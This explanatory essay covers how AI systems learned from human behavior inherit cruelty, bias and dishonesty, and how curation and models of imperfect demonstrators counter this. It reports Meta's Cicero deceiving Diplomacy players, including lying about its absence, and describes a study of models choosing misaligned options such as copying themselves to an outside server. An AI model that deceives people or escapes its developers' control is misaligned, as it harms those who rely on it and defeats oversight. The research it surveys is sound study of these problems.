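# Keeping Cruelty, Bias and Dishonesty Out of Values Learned from Human Behavior

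## How learning from people passes on their misconduct

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want, or what they consider right, from evidence such as their behavior, instead of programming it in. It is appealing because programming values in works badly. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) gives the example of an agent that robs a pharmacy because its designer rewarded it only for getting the drug. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, and the right response may change with the situation. Examples of human behavior are plentiful, though, and most already follow rules that no engineer thought to write down.

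A demonstration is a recorded piece of behavior from which a system learns, such as a drive, a decision, a conversation or a text. Any large collection of demonstrations will include cruelty, bias and dishonesty, and a system that learns from the whole collection has no built-in way to tell which parts its designers want it to ignore. From here on, an unethical demonstration is one that contains conduct that is wrong by some stated standard, not merely clumsy or mistaken.

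### A car that learned from drivers

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). He said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code and version 12 had almost none (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). According to Musk, the new version had no code for stopping at stop signs, and instead trained on video from Tesla cars already on the road and mimicked their drivers.

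At one intersection the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted marker without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was sitting beside Musk, cited data that Tesla had analyzed and said that only 0.5 percent of people stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. The 0.5 percent figure was a spoken remark, and Kothari gives neither a sample size nor a definition of stopping, so it is best taken as a rough indication that full stops are rare.

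### What imitation optimizes

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Write π(a|s) for the probability that a policy gives to action a in situation s. The most direct way to get a policy out of demonstrations is behavioral cloning: train a system to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, then have it take the action it predicts. Given N recorded pairs of a situation sᵢ and an action aᵢ, training adjusts π to minimize

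L(π) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

Each term is small if the policy gave high probability to what the person did, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

To find the minimum, group the records by situation, and let p(a|s) be the share of demonstrators in situation s who took action a. The average loss in that situation is −Σₐ p(a|s) log π(a|s), which is the same as

−Σₐ p(a|s) log p(a|s) + Σₐ p(a|s) log [p(a|s) / π(a|s)]

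The sum on the left depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π(a|s) equals p(a|s) for every action. The best possible clone therefore repeats every action, good or bad, exactly as often as people did.

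Suppose that Tesla had 1,000 recorded approaches to a stop sign and that drivers stopped fully in five of them, the rate Elluswamy gave. A policy that stops with probability 0.005 has an average loss of about 0.03, using natural logarithms. A policy that stops 99 times in 100 has a loss of about 4.6, more than a hundred times as high. Training uses only this loss to compare the two, so it favors the policy that usually breaks the law.

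Real systems fall short of this optimum because they rarely meet exactly the same situation twice and have to generalize from similar ones. Their behavior also depends on how they turn probabilities into actions. If the car always takes its most probable action, it will never stop, because this rule makes the majority's misconduct universal. The rule helps where misconduct is rare, since the car would not copy the one driver in two hundred who mounts the curb.

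Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what people are trying to achieve from how they behave. It represents their goals as a reward function, which gives numerical scores to situations and actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, whereas IRL starts from observed behavior and searches for the reward function that would explain it. Goals can carry over to situations missing from the record, while habits may not. But IRL has to assume something about how reliably people pursue their goals (one common assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that they pick better actions more often). If drivers hardly ever stop at stop signs, the obvious explanation is then that they put little value on stopping. A car that optimized the inferred reward would roll through stop signs that no Tesla had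 ever filmed. Wu and Lin cite a warning from Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz that IRL may inherit the unethical biases of its training data.

Language models begin as imitators too. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. The loss is the one given above, with the text so far as the situation and the next token, a word or a piece of one, as the action. If an insult follows a certain kind of opening one time in ten in the training text, a perfectly trained model produces an insult there just as often. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually applies the same loss to a much smaller set of example responses that developers have chosen. The model then learns to imitate those responses, including any dishonesty in them. Developers often add other kinds of training afterwards, but these start from a model that has already learned to imitate people.

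### Error, wrongdoing and bias

A car's cameras may record the same few seconds of a rolling stop whether the driver made an error or intentionally did wrong. One driver may have wanted to stop but missed a sign hidden behind a tree. Another may have seen the sign, checked for police and chosen to keep going, which is wrong at least by the standard of traffic law.

Bias may not show in any single recording. Suppose drivers wait for some groups of pedestrians slightly less often than for others. Each driver who failed to wait could point to a reason, such as the light or the traffic behind, and a reviewer who watched the clips one by one might approve them all. The bias appears only in how often drivers wait for each group, and behavioral cloning copies those frequencies. So a method that looks for bad examples one at a time can catch a good deal of wrongdoing and still pass on a bias intact.

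In principle, a system could learn how people misbehave without ever misbehaving itself. A self-driving car needs to account for drivers who roll through stop signs, so that it doesn't pull out on the assumption that the car on its left will stop. Likewise, a language model that helps people recognize fraud needs information about how fraud works. Plain behavioral cloning can't separate learning about misconduct from imitating it, because the system's prediction of what a person would do is also its choice of what to do.

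### The regulator and the rolling stop

Tesla's dispute with its regulator over stop signs began before version 12 and did not start with imitation. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the company released a "rolling stop" function on October 20, 2020, which let cars pass through all-way-stop intersections at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The car came to a complete stop unless seven conditions held: the function was switched on in the settings, the car was approaching an all-way stop, its speed was below 5.6 miles per hour, the system detected no relevant moving cars, it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

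A checklist like this is the work of engineers, not a habit that a network learned from data. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs* also attributes the behavior to intentional programming. After two meetings in January 2022 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, Tesla agreed to disable the function in a recall covering 53,822 vehicles. NHTSA objected that entering an intersection without a full stop may raise the risk of collision, though Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries that the function had caused. The case for the function was presumably that a slow roll through an empty intersection harms nobody and is what people do anyway. The recall removed the rolling stop from the code but not from the data on human driving, from which version 12 later learned it.

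A much larger recall followed in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it covered all 362,758 vehicles with the beta version of FSD, and that NHTSA's examples of unsafe behavior at intersections included driving straight from a turn-only lane and not stopping completely. Musk made his remark about insistent regulators six months later, probably partly because of this recall.

NHTSA's current investigation of FSD, opened on October 7, 2025, covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports concern cars that entered intersections against a red light or moved into opposing lanes. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven on, and several incidents happened at a single intersection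 in Joppa, Maryland. Few human drivers stop at a red light and then drive through it, so this looks more like a failure to read the signal than like copied misconduct, although NHTSA names no cause. These incidents are therefore not good evidence that FSD learned to break traffic laws from its drivers.

The investigation partly covers stop signs. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on December 3, NHTSA defined the alleged defect to include improper responses to signs and asked Tesla to explain its "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control" feature. By then the agency had 62 complaints. Tesla needed more time to answer. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated January 15, the company had searched its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation. The search returned many unrelated items, and staff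 still had 8,313 records to read by hand. NHTSA's second memo of that title (2026), dated March 20, gave Tesla until April 17 to complete its last answers. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the matter since, so the investigation is probably still open. NHTSA upgraded a separate FSD investigation, about poor visibility, to a full engineering analysis.

A newer complaint, closer to ordinary human misconduct, alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools. It is the subject of NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petitioner supplied three video links, and when NHTSA opened the petition on October 9, it had not yet decided whether to grant it. Even if the allegation is true, it does not show whether the cars learned to speed from people or Tesla's engineers set the speeds.

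### Ethics shaping and the decent majority

If most people behave well most of the time, a record of their behavior might serve as the ethical standard. Wu and Lin's method, "ethics shaping", assumes that most human behavior is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing. A designer writes a reward function for the task alone, such as shopping, and adds records of people doing other ordinary things, such as jogging or wandering about. The method then adjusts the agent's reward wherever its behavior differs sharply from theirs.

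The adjustment compares each action's probability under the agent's current policy with its probability under a policy estimated from the human data. The agent receives a penalty if it is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take (their probability is below a threshold near zero). Wu and Lin's examples are cutting in line and hurting people. If people nearly always take an action (their probability is above a high threshold) and the agent is less likely to take it, the agent receives a bonus for taking it, as with helping someone who is badly injured. Otherwise, the reward is unchanged. The size of the penalty or bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, multiplied by a weight that the designer sets.

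Wu and Lin tried this in three small simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk, earning 20 points for reaching it and losing one for each step before that. The room holds 16 babies, five of them crying, and the task reward doesn't depend on how the robot treats them. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot has many ways to be considerate without losing points. With ethics shaping, it ran over fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones, and it learned the route about as quickly. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because it could plan its route with them in mind. In the second simulation, a car on a busy road learned to avoid injured cats, with no significant change in collisions. In the third, it learned to pick up elderly people with dementia who were stranded in traffic, though its driving score fell slightly.

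These results show that an agent can learn a rule from behavior through this mechanism. They do not test whether human behavior supplies the right rules, because Wu and Lin generated the human data themselves. In the milk task, they built in a decent majority by simulating people who spared quiet babies and comforted neighboring crying ones with 95 percent probability.

At a stop sign, the method penalizes the correct action, stopping, because people almost never do it. With Elluswamy's 0.5 percent as the human probability of stopping and a lower threshold of 1 percent, a car that stops nine times in ten incurs a penalty of about 4.4 times the designer's weight. Rolling through earns the bonus because nearly everybody does it.

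Misconduct can be passed on even when the figure is less extreme than Elluswamy's. Wu and Lin's formula for estimating the human policy treats each recorded action as a vote that the action is right. When there are two possible actions and the confidence setting is their 0.95, the odds of the leading action are multiplied by 19 for each vote it is ahead. If six drivers roll through a stop sign and four stop, the formula puts the probability of rolling at 99.7 percent. The assumption that most behavior is ethical therefore has to hold in every situation the agent may meet, not just overall.

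Wu and Lin offer a partial defense, which is to collect data from people with diverse objectives so that the bad habits peculiar to any one pursuit average out. This should work against the recklessness of couriers on a deadline. It cannot work against a temptation everyone shares, such as the wish to save a few seconds, which drivers have wherever they are going. The assumption is much safer for grave wrongs, which nearly everyone avoids. One could also reply that if almost all drivers roll through, then rolling is the real norm and the law is out of date. That may be right, but counting drivers cannot settle which standard to apply.

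Researchers and developers have tried four other approaches. They can remove the rolling stops from the training data, so that the car learns only from the few drivers who halted. They can model drivers as imperfect and try to infer from a careless stop what the driver intended. They can keep every recording but label the rolling stops as bad, in the hope that the car will learn to recognize them without imitating them. Or they can judge the car's driving against written principles, regardless of what most people do. For the car, those principles are the traffic code, and for a language model they are a document often called a constitution.

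## Removing bad examples before training

The most direct way to keep a car from learning the rolling stop is to delete the recordings of it. A perfect clone of the remaining drivers always stops. Deletion requires no theory of why drivers roll through stop signs and no change to the training algorithm. It is one form of data curation, which means choosing, removing, reweighting or rewriting examples before a system learns from them.

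One reason to remove bad examples before training, instead of correcting the model afterwards, is that making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it something new. OpenAI gave this reason in a 2022 post about its image generator DALL·E 2. Later training may also hide what a model learned early without removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models whose weights anyone can download and alter, reports that existing safety training has struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of training designed to undo it. Undoing the safety training would not reveal a bad habit that the model had never learned.

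*Deep Ignorance* is about dangerous technical knowledge, though, which a model can't easily work out for itself. A model needs much less information to lie, so the argument is probably weaker for dishonesty than for biological weapons.

### From a written standard to a filter

Curation starts with a written standard. A standard for obeying stop signs, for example, has to state whether a car creeping at half a mile per hour has stopped. OpenAI wrote specifications for two categories, graphic violence and sexual content, and then collected a few hundred images that fit each category and a few hundred that did not. It used these images to train a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an image is to belong to the category.

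A few hundred examples don't cover hundreds of millions of images, so OpenAI improved the classifier in rounds. People labeled images it had flagged, most of which were harmless, and training on these labels made it flag fewer harmless images. To find the bad images it missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labeled data, identified the bad images these versions tended to miss, and searched the full collection for similar images to label.

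A blocklist requires less computation than a classifier. It flags any document that contains certain words, regardless of how the words are used. Some developers combine the two methods. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* pipeline, roughly 90 percent of documents contained fewer than two terms from a list of about 6,000 and passed without further review. A classifier reviewed the rest.

The developer then sets a threshold and removes every example in the dataset that scores above it. This makes the dataset smaller and changes its mix. Developers can make up the size by repeating examples that passed, and they can partly restore the mix by giving some examples more weight. OpenAI gives the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs, counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. OpenAI needed such weights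 because its own filter had removed a disproportionate number of images of women.

The last step is to train a model on the filtered data and test it against one trained on the original data with the same settings. Without this comparison, a developer knows what the filter removed but not how that changed the model. OpenAI ran this test with GLIDE, an earlier image model, and the filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content when people asked for it.

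### What the filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 examples and 2 percent of them, or 20,000, are bad. A filter catches 90 percent of the bad examples and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones (false positives). It removes 18,000 bad examples and 49,000 good ones. Of the 933,000 examples left, 2,000 are bad, or about 0.2 percent.

The filter has cut the share of bad examples by almost nine tenths, but nearly three quarters of the examples it removed were good. That proportion rises as bad examples get rarer. If only 0.1 percent of the examples were bad, the same filter would remove 900 bad ones and 49,950 good ones, about 55 good for each bad.

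Lowering the threshold catches more bad examples but also produces more false positives. How many more depends on how well the classifier separates good examples from bad ones. The table assumes that their scores follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the middle row matches the example above.

| Bad examples caught | Good examples flagged | Bad removed | Good removed | Bad remaining | Bad share of what remains |
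|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8% | 14,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 0.61% |
| 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 2,000 | 0.21% |
| 99% | 27% | 19,800 | 269,000 | 200 | 0.03% |

Moving from the top row to the middle row removes about ten good examples for each additional bad one, and moving from the middle row to the bottom row removes about 120. A developer with data to spare may accept that loss. OpenAI set its threshold to catch nearly everything and lost about 5 percent of its dataset, most of which did not violate its policy. Even a low percentage can be a large amount of data, since 0.2 percent of a 500-billion-token training set is a billion tokens.

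These averages conceal a bigger problem, which is that misconduct is common in some situations and rare in others. If a filter catches a fraction r of bad examples and wrongly flags a fraction f of good ones, it multiplies the ratio of bad to good by

(1 − r) / (1 − f)

With r at 0.9 and f at 0.05, the ratio of bad to good examples falls by a factor of 9.5. That is enough if one driver in fifty misbehaves, but not in the previous section's example, where 995 of 1,000 approaches to a stop sign were rolling stops and five were full stops. On average, the filter leaves 99.5 rolling stops and 4.75 full stops, so a car trained to imitate the remaining examples would still roll through about 95 percent of the time. To get that below 1 percent with the same false-positive rate, the filter would have to catch 99.995 percent of the rolling stops.

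Removing examples of drivers who fail to stop at stop signs may be feasible, because a program can check whether the recorded speed ever reached zero. No instrument measures cruelty or dishonesty in a comparable way. Where bad conduct is the norm, a developer therefore needs either a nearly perfect filter or good examples from another source.

### Cleaner text for GPT-2

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of cleaner training text. They took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half, and had language models continue each first half 25 times. An automated tool, Perspective API, scored every continuation for toxicity, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. They counted scores of at least 0.5 as toxic.

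GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, produced at least one toxic continuation for 48 percent of the harmless openings it was given and 88 percent of the toxic ones. After Gehman and colleagues pretrained it further on non-toxic web text, those figures fell to 23 and 59 percent. As a check, they pretrained another copy on toxic text instead, and its figures rose to 77 and 96 percent. Blocking the original model from producing any word on a list of slurs and swearwords lowered its figures only to 43 and 81 percent.

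The test is demanding because one toxic continuation in 25 attempts is enough to count. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, 23 percent would correspond to about one toxic continuation in a hundred, down from about one in forty. The scores are also imperfect. When the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves, they agreed with the scoring tool on 80 percent.

The toxicity that remained after GPT-2 was trained further on clean text is weak evidence about removing bad examples before training, because GPT-2 had already learned from toxic text. Some of the remaining toxicity may come from that earlier training. Some of it comes from the openings, since a model that continues text well will tend to follow an insult with another. Every model, including the ones that Gehman and colleagues had tried to detoxify, produced at least one extremely toxic continuation for each of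 327 openings. Many of these openings were toxic themselves, and others were harmless but ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

### Removing stories about bad AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model trained on a lot of text about deceptive, power-seeking AI behaves that way itself when it takes the role of an AI assistant. The study compared models trained from the start with and without the unwanted text about AI systems. The filter would have let through a story about a crooked accountant unless it also mentioned something like a robot. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about removing human cruelty or dishonesty, though it is good evidence about curation as a method.

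The filter was a blocklist. It removed any document that contained certain terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or certain combinations, such as "robot" together with "kills". Tice and colleagues tuned the list on 529 hand-labeled documents. They wanted it to catch all 230 that showed AI or other non-human intelligences in conflict with people, and to flag less than 10 percent of the training data. The final list flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, including much harmless text, such as a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. Because the list was tuned on those 230 documents, catching all of them is weak evidence that it catches every such document elsewhere. The researchers considered the filter too crude for commercial use.

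The researchers replaced the flagged documents with random repeats of documents that had passed, so that every model trained on the same amount of ordinary text, 500 billion tokens followed by 50 billion of higher quality. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. A complete training run cost about $35,000.

Other versions received additional documents written by language models for this purpose, which made up about 1 percent of the training data. In one set, an AI facing a high-stakes decision chose the misaligned option, one that went against what its developers wanted. In the other set, the AI chose well, and the text explained why.

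Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI discovers a flaw that would let it copy itself to an outside server, and can either exploit the flaw or report it. The additional documents covered the situations in the 2,671 main questions, and no documents were written for the 1,503 held-out questions. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. "Post-training" refers to the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Here, those stages were supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then training on pairs of better and worse responses.

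| Training data | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad AI examples | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Unfiltered, plus good AI examples | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Filtered, plus good AI examples | 4% | 4% | 16% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples to unfiltered data helped much more. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered data contained hardly any examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas the added documents often described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it. Results from a personality test fit this explanation. Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered model on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which the researchers attribute to its answers being closer to random guessing.

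The good examples closely resembled the test, which may explain part of their success. Testing on held-out questions reduces this concern somewhat, but those questions had the same format and dealt with similar dilemmas. When Tice and colleagues tried fiction about virtuous AI characters instead, the results were much worse. The good documents also lowered average scores on general ability tests from 49 to 45 percent, while filtering lowered them to 48.

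Post-training shrank the benefit of filtering from 14 percentage points to 4. The gap depended on the instructions before each question, and it was 10 points when they told the model that it was an AI assistant. The benefit of adding good examples mostly remained after post-training. With good examples in the data, filtering no longer made a consistent difference. The filtered version did slightly worse without instructions (16 percent against 13) and slightly better when the instructions called for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant (7 against 9). Unexpectedly, the model with additional bad examples ended up better than the unfiltered one, which is relevant to whether developers should keep bad examples and label them.

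Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless material, mostly programming and multiple-choice questions, and the earlier tendencies did not return. This weakens the argument that later training only covers over early habits, but harmless training is a mild test. Neither filtering nor good examples protected the models when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

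Good examples also have the advantage that they can be added late in training, whereas a developer who finds a gap in a filter may have to repeat all of pretraining. Tice and colleagues added good documents only in about the last 1 percent of the base model's training. This reduced misaligned choices to 1 percent in the base model and 15 percent after post-training. They trained each version only once, so small differences between versions could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 31 and 9 percent.

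### Cicero and the truthful subset

Lies are harder to filter than insults or mentions of killer robots, because a lie can use the same words as a sincere promise. The board game Diplomacy offers a rare way to tell them apart. Seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, make non-binding promises, and then all reveal their moves at once, so anyone can compare a player's promises with their moves.

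Meta built an AI system named Cicero to play the game Diplomacy. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report training its dialogue model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. Many of those messages were lies. Andrew Goff, an expert player on the project, told Vice that the model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data" and that Cicero played better when it didn't lie.

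The team kept the lies in the dialogue model's training data, but labeled each human message with the moves it would imply if it were sincere. These labels allowed a separate planning program to steer the dialogue model. A second model, the "intent model", produced the labels by predicting players' moves from their conversations. If it had learned from liars, it might have labeled a promise of support with the attack that followed, so the team trained it on a "truthful" subset of the data. During a game, the planner supplied the moves that Cicero intended, and the dialogue model wrote a message to match.

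According to its supplement, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* filtered out lies by using a language model to estimate, for each turn, how likely a player was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The researchers then removed the 5 percent of turns with the highest scores. This method would probably miss lies that nobody noticed or that had nothing to do with moves. The fixed cut also limits the method. If 10 percent of turns contained a lie, half of those turns would remain even if the scoring were perfect. The truthful subset, together with other changes, improved the labels, which matched the content of messages 97 percent of the time on a small test set, compared with 77 percent for a simpler method.

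Cicero then played 40 games in an online league and scored more than double the average of its human opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Peter Park, a researcher at MIT, told Courthouse News that he found this description "suspiciously rosy", because well-timed betrayal is an advantage in Diplomacy. He and several colleagues went through the game records.

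Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, found many deceptions that Meta's paper had not mentioned. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded there, and once England was reassured, it told Germany that they could go ahead. Elsewhere, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. When a player asked where it had been during a ten-minute technical failure, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

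These cases probably have different causes. Cicero's planner recalculated its plan whenever a message arrived and gave little weight to staying consistent with earlier dialogue, so it could break a promise that had matched the plan when Cicero made it. No filter on the training messages would prevent this. Park attributes deception in general to training tasks where deceiving is the best way to do well.

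The North Sea promise is harder to excuse as a change of plan, since Cicero had already arranged the attack with Germany. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Their check for such messages caught only 65 percent of the bad messages in a small test. Another check rejected messages that would worsen Cicero's prospects, for instance by revealing an attack to its target. That check favors concealment regardless of what the dialogue model learned from people. The excuse about a girlfriend looks like imitation of how human players explain an absence. It implied no moves, so neither the lie score nor the planner could affect it.

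Meta replied that its models "are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to the New York Post, as relayed by the blog Prophecy Update (2024). Meta did not dispute the transcripts in that reply. Cicero failed the standard its developers had set, although the rules of Diplomacy allow lying and few players would call a well-timed betrayal unethical.

Later research suggests that Cicero was still more honest than the people it learned from. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) had people play two dozen games with it. Cicero won most of them, but the USC Information Sciences Institute, where one of the researchers works, reported that it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. The truthful subset may be part of the reason, but so may the planner, which tied messages to intended moves, or Cicero's limited ability to persuade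 people. Bakhtin and colleagues measured how the subset affected the accuracy of their labels, but apparently not how often Cicero would have lied without it.

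## Modeling the demonstrator as imperfect

A learner that allows for people falling short of what they value can be trained without deleting their bad behavior from the data. A driver who rolls through a stop sign probably still wants nobody to get hurt. If a system could infer that goal and discount the lapse, it could learn from careless drivers to drive better than any of them.

To do this, the system needs a model of how people fall short. A demonstrator is suboptimal if their actions don't fully achieve the reward that the model attributes to them. This includes both a driver who misses a sign and one who ignores it. Most experiments have studied mistakes caused by a lack of skill, such as a robot operator's fumbles or a weak chess player's blunders. Whether the same methods work on cruelty or bias depends largely on what they assume about the pattern of people's failures.

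### Boltzmann rationality

The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. The number β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the person picks better actions. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", with the probabilities scaled to add up to one. Suppose stopping at a sign is worth one unit more than rolling through it. A driver then stops 50 percent of the time if β is 0, 73 percent if β is 1, and 95 percent if β is 3.

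IRL applies the formula in reverse, searching for the reward function, and sometimes also the β, that makes the recorded actions most probable. If 995 of 1,000 drivers roll through a stop sign, the odds of rolling are 199 to 1, so β times the difference in Q between rolling and stopping is about 5.3. The records determine only this product, so drivers might care a lot about rolling and choose rather carelessly, or care a little and choose very consistently.

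The records do determine which of two actions gets the higher Q. Since β can't be negative, it is always the one people take more often in that situation. The model can therefore treat a lapse as noise only if the lapse is rare.

### Estimating who is reliable

One improvement is to stop assuming that everybody is equally reliable. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, used the fact that datasets often record who gave each demonstration. Their method, ILEED, assumes that there is one optimal policy π* and that each demonstrator i mixes it with random choice:

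πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) π*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|

The expertise ρᵢ(s) runs from 0 (completely random) to 1 (optimal), and |A| is the number of available actions. Expertise can depend on the situation, so a driver can be reliable on highways and careless at intersections. Training estimates π* and each demonstrator's expertise together, making the recorded actions as probable as possible, so nobody has to label the demonstrators as good or bad. If every ρ is 1, the method is behavioral cloning.

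In one simulated task, an agent learned to avoid obstacles from one competent demonstrator and nine almost random ones. It scored 0.91 out of a possible 1 with ILEED and 0.18 with behavioral cloning, though cloning reached only 0.63 even when all ten demonstrators were competent. Beliaev and colleagues also used recordings of six people operating a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Across different subsets of the operators, ILEED succeeded 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 62 percent for the best competing method. With all six operators' recordings, the two methods tied at 78 percent.

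They then tested the expertise estimates on chess endgames, using a database of about ten million games. They sorted players into five groups by rating but did not give the model the ratings. The estimated expertise rose with each group, from 0.921 for the weakest players to 0.933 for the strongest. Chess probably suits the method well, because strong players tend to agree on good moves and weak players make many different mistakes. Wrongdoing is often less varied. For example, people who cheat on their taxes tend to understate what they owe.

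### Two carers

Suppose a system learns how to treat residents of a nursing home from the records of two carers. Each carer dealt with 100 cases in which a resident was slow or difficult. Carer A acted kindly in 90 of them, and carer B acted cruelly in 70. The system assumes that both carers share one reward function and that each has their own β of at least zero.

Log-likelihood is a common measure of how well a model explains the records. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to what happened. A model that treats a carer's 100 choices as coin flips scores 100 × ln 0.5, or −69.3. If the reward favors kindness, the best β for carer A gives kindness a probability of 0.9, which raises the score by 36.8 to −32.5. Carer B mostly chose the action this reward ranks as worse, so B's best β is zero, which gives no gain over chance. If the reward favors cruelty instead,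 A's best β is zero, and fitting B gains 8.2. The kind reward therefore explains the records much better. A system that optimized it would be kind every time, whereas a clone of both carers would be cruel in 40 percent of cases.

Adding more carers like B changes the result:

| Carers | Cruel acts in the records | Gain if the reward favors kindness | Gain if it favors cruelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and one B | 40% | 36.8 | 8.2 |
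| A and four Bs | 58% | 36.8 | 32.9 |
| A and five Bs | 60% | 36.8 | 41.1 |
| A and one carer who is cruel in 95 of 100 cases | 52.5% | 36.8 | 49.5 |

With four Bs, the model still infers that kindness is better, even though most of the recorded acts are cruel, because A is so consistent. This is an advantage over cloning. With five Bs, the inferred reward favors cruelty and the model treats A's kindness as noise. A system that optimized this reward would be cruel every time, which is worse than the clone. One very consistent cruel carer has the same effect as five ordinary ones. The method gives more weight to consistent people whether or not they are good, so it works to the extent that good people are more consistent.

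Dropping the rule that β can't be negative would let the model describe somebody who reliably picks the worse action, but two explanations would then tie. Either kindness is better and B reliably gets it wrong, or cruelty is better and A reliably gets it wrong, and both gain exactly 45.0 over chance. More records of the same kind would not break the tie. This is a simple case of a theorem explained in a later section.

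### Letting people be consistently wrong

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, gave each demonstrator a second kind of imperfection. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator i follows the Boltzmann formula with their own βᵢ, but pursues the reward r + bᵢ, where r is the shared true reward and bᵢ is a personal distortion. Carer B could then be modeled as having the same underlying reward as A plus a distortion that favors cruelty, instead of as random.

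In simulated grid worlds with five flawed demonstrators, IRLEED did 30 percent better on average than ordinary IRL. When the demonstrators visited one corner more often than its reward justified, ordinary IRL overvalued that corner, and IRLEED mostly corrected the error. On two Atari games, using recordings of a trained program and of human players, IRLEED did 17 percent better than the same algorithm without a model of the demonstrators. The human recordings had different colors and timing from the simulator, so this test largely measured how well IRLEED handles mismatched data.

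The grid-world result depends on how Beliaev and Pedarsani generated the distortions. They drew each one at random, with an average of zero, so different people's distortions tended to cancel out, which would not happen with a prejudice that most people share.

They also point out that the basic method could set the shared reward to zero and explain everyone's behavior by their distortions. To prevent this, they penalize large distortions, which pulls the shared reward toward the average of what people seem to want. In a simplified version where every carer has a β of 1, A's record implies a preference for kindness of about 2.2 units, and each B's record implies a preference for cruelty of about 0.85. The average favors kindness with two Bs and cruelty with three. The full method also estimates β, so the number of Bs needed to reverse the result could differ, but a large enough cruel majority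 would still make the shared reward favor cruelty.

The method in *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works better when most of the behavior is bad. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same two ways of acting, one optimal and one not, in different and unknown proportions. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator took each action. Because the proportions differ, these predictions contain information about which actions come from the same way of acting, and the method converts them into a probability that each action is optimal. In simulated control tasks where no demonstrator acted optimally more than 15 percent of the time, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on the optimal actions alone.

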